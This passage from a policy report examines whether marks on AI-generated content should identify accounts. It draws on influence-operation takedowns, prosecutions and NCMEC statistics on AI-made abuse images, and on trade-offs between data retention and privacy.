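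An account mark might have been more useful against the Iranian operation, which placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. If the articles had carried account numbers, one suspicious piece could have led OpenAI to others by supposedly unrelated authors. But OpenAI could make the same connection from the group's chats, because the group used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors.

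Neither investigation led to anyone being publicly named. Both groups connected through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, and OpenAI could not identify the Iranian actor. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI passed its information to the authorities. Knowing the country and the method was enough to expose each campaign and close its accounts.

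### Prosecutions over AI-made abuse images

People who run open-weight models have no account for investigators to trace, but they can still get caught when they share the images they make. In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors alleged in 2024 that a Wisconsin man had used Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, to make thousands of sexual images of children. He allegedly sent some of them to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram. Instagram reported the man's account, and police found more than 13,000 AI-generated images on his laptop, along with evidence of the prompts. In February 2025 the judge dismissed a charge of possessing the images, ruling that the Constitution protects private possession of such virtual material at home, but left other charges in place. Prosecutors appealed.

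The same month, Europol, the EU's police agency, announced 25 arrests over AI-generated abuse images. The investigation grew out of the arrest of a Danish man who ran a website selling access to such images. Police had identified 273 suspects, apparently through the site.

Other cases are harder to assess. The Florida Attorney General's Office cites a 135-year prison sentence for a man who possessed child abuse images, some of them AI-generated, but its short summary leaves out how investigators found him.

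### Reports from companies that can see the account

American companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs for the police. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts the 2025 figure at 1.5 million, but most of those reports did not involve anyone making an image.

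| What the 2025 reports describe | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse images that Amazon found in AI training data | More than 1.1 million |
| Similar finds by other companies | More than 12,000 |
| Users who altered or otherwise processed an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and wrote a prompt to try to generate abuse images | More than 30,000 |
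| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse images | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as abusive chats | More than 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | More than 200,000 |

The Amazon figure misled many people. Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* notes that all 380,000 of the company's reports from the first half of 2025 were matches to abuse images already on file. Part of the confusion comes from the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies tick it for different reasons.

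That leaves about 182,000 reports in which a user possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse images. In about 175,000 of them (96%), the user had put a file into an AI tool. A company that sees this on its own service doesn't need a mark to find the account, because the request arrives with whatever login and network address the user has. NCMEC does not publish how many of these reports name an account.

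NCMEC treats a report as ready for police if it contains enough to act on, usually details of the user, the images and a possible location for the child or the offender. More than 10% of all industry reports in 2025 did not contain enough to establish where the offence took place. Among companies that filed at least 100 reports, NCMEC lists twelve for which more than half of the reports lacked this information, including Amazon's AI services, X.AI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI. Reports from Amazon and X.AI improved markedly in early 2026. Amazon's training-data reports were a special case because the company had collected the files from outside sources. Amazon told Engadget it had warned NCMEC in advance that it would not have enough information to make these reports actionable (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

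Police also lack reliable labels for AI-generated material, which a mark saying only "AI-made" could provide. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the reporting companies had labelled only about 11,000. NCMEC calls this labelling critical to deciding which reports to investigate first, since a real photograph may show a child who is in danger now.

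Analysts would need to handle AI marks carefully, because a marked image may still have a real victim. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children depicted in AI-generated abuse material, often made by altering ordinary photographs or existing abuse images. In many of these cases, the offender had direct access to the child. Analysts could miss these cases if they gave every marked file low priority.

### From an account to a conviction

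An account mark identifies whoever asked for the content, but the offence is often what somebody did with it later. Suppose a stranger crops the minister's picture, removes the "AI-generated" label and posts it before an election as a genuine photograph. An account number would lead investigators to the satirist, who had labelled it properly. The stranger might never have used the image service. In a school, one pupil may make a fake nude and another may send it round, and the mark would not identify the second.

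The account may also be the weakest part of the evidence. If a mark points to the right account 99.9% of the time, but 5% of the accounts involved in abuse are stolen or shared, the chance that the account's owner made the picture is about 94.9%. A perfect mark, with no coincidental matches, would raise that only to 95%.

A provider's record is more useful in court than a mark because investigators can check it against other sources. It may hold a network address to compare with an internet provider's logs, or a time to compare with a suspect's movements. The FCC's case against Kramer included emails, payments and an interview in which Kramer said the choice of caller ID number was deliberate. This evidence established intent, which a mark cannot do. A traced mark is probably best treated as a lead that might justify searching a device, where police may find the prompts.

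### What each side asks for

Officials tend to present attribution as a deterrent. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) quoted Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, warning robocallers that "we will find you and you will pay". Damien Diggs, a former US Attorney, expects many more warrants like the one OpenAI received, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2025). Europol, however, said when it announced its arrests that the growing volume of AI-made abuse images makes it harder for investigators to identify offenders or victims.

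Victims' advocates want offenders identified partly to stop ongoing abuse. NCMEC says that fake images have had "devastating consequences" for some children and families, and that the makers are often classmates. Taking an image down does little for a pupil who still shares a classroom with its maker. It also does little when an offender uses a fake nude to extort real ones, because the blackmail can continue after every public copy is gone.

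Civil-liberties groups accept that some of these searches are justified. Pfefferkorn, who works on surveillance law at Stanford, thought the ChatGPT warrant was properly limited to one suspect, against whom agents had ample evidence. But Pfefferkorn fears that police will also demand the names of everyone who entered a certain prompt, including prompts about protests or abortion. Courts have already allowed police to demand the names of everyone who searched for a particular address, which may expose people with innocent reasons for searching, such as a pizza courier. Pfefferkorn says of stored data that "if you keep it, they will come". Google stopped storing Android users' location history after many similar demands, and Jennifer Lynch of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants AI companies to limit the data they collect.

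OpenAI still receives few government requests for user data. It received 71 in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half, and disclosed data on 132 accounts. OpenAI requires each request to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue" (OpenAI, 2025). A picture alone would rarely meet that condition, but a generation number in the file would. This would apply to harmless pictures, such as one of a minister asleep, as well as to images of child abuse.

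### Thirty days of records, or none

The cases provide a rough test of what investigators would lose if marks showed only that content was AI-made. In the table's middle column, the provider deletes its generation records after 30 days. In the last column, it never holds anything that connects a request to a person, as with blind-signed tokens and sealed hardware.

| Case | AI-only mark, records for 30 days | AI-only mark, no records |
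|---|---|---|
| Biden robocall | ElevenLabs still finds the account within a week | Telephone records still lead to Kramer |
| Dark-web forums | OpenAI can supply a month of chats; the suspect's own remarks still identify him | The remarks still identify him |
| Storm-2139 | Little change, since Microsoft kept prompts and images for at most 30 days | Microsoft might notice the theft only when customers queried their bills |
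| Influence operations | OpenAI sees a month of internal reports at a time | OpenAI has nothing to read |
| Abuse images on AI services | Companies still report uploads as they happen | Companies can block a file but have no user to report |

Short retention does little harm to an investigation when somebody notices the misuse quickly, but the timing can be close. In the robocall case, Carpenter made the recording on 20 January, so a 30-day record would have expired on 19 February, four days before news reports named Carpenter on 23 February. New Hampshire had sent preservation notices to several companies on 6 February, which would normally stop such a deletion. When American companies report child abuse material, they must preserve the contents of the report for a year, so a short limit on ordinary records doesn't erase that evidence.

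Leaving the account number out of the mark mainly hurts people who find out late. If a student discovers after four months that a fake nude has been circulating, only that number could still identify the account that made it. Without it, police would have to search the phones and social media accounts of the people who shared the picture. That often works in a school, where there are few suspects, but much less often against an anonymous stranger. Nobody seems to publish figures on how long victims take to find such images, so the size of this loss is guesswork.

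Keeping no records would do far more harm. Most of the 175,000 reports about users who put abuse files into AI tools would either end or be of no use to police, and OpenAI could not have discovered who ran the think tank. Sealed software could still block the files, which would protect some children from further abuse of their images, but the person who uploaded them would remain free and may have access to a child.

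A provider could instead delete ordinary records quickly and keep those that its safety filters flag. Microsoft's reviewers already work in roughly this way, since they may open a customer's stored prompts only after the monitoring system has flagged them. How much this protects ordinary users depends on what the filters flag. Microsoft's complaint lists depictions of public figures among the risks that its image service screens prompts for, so a request for an image of a sleeping minister could be kept alongside records of crimes.
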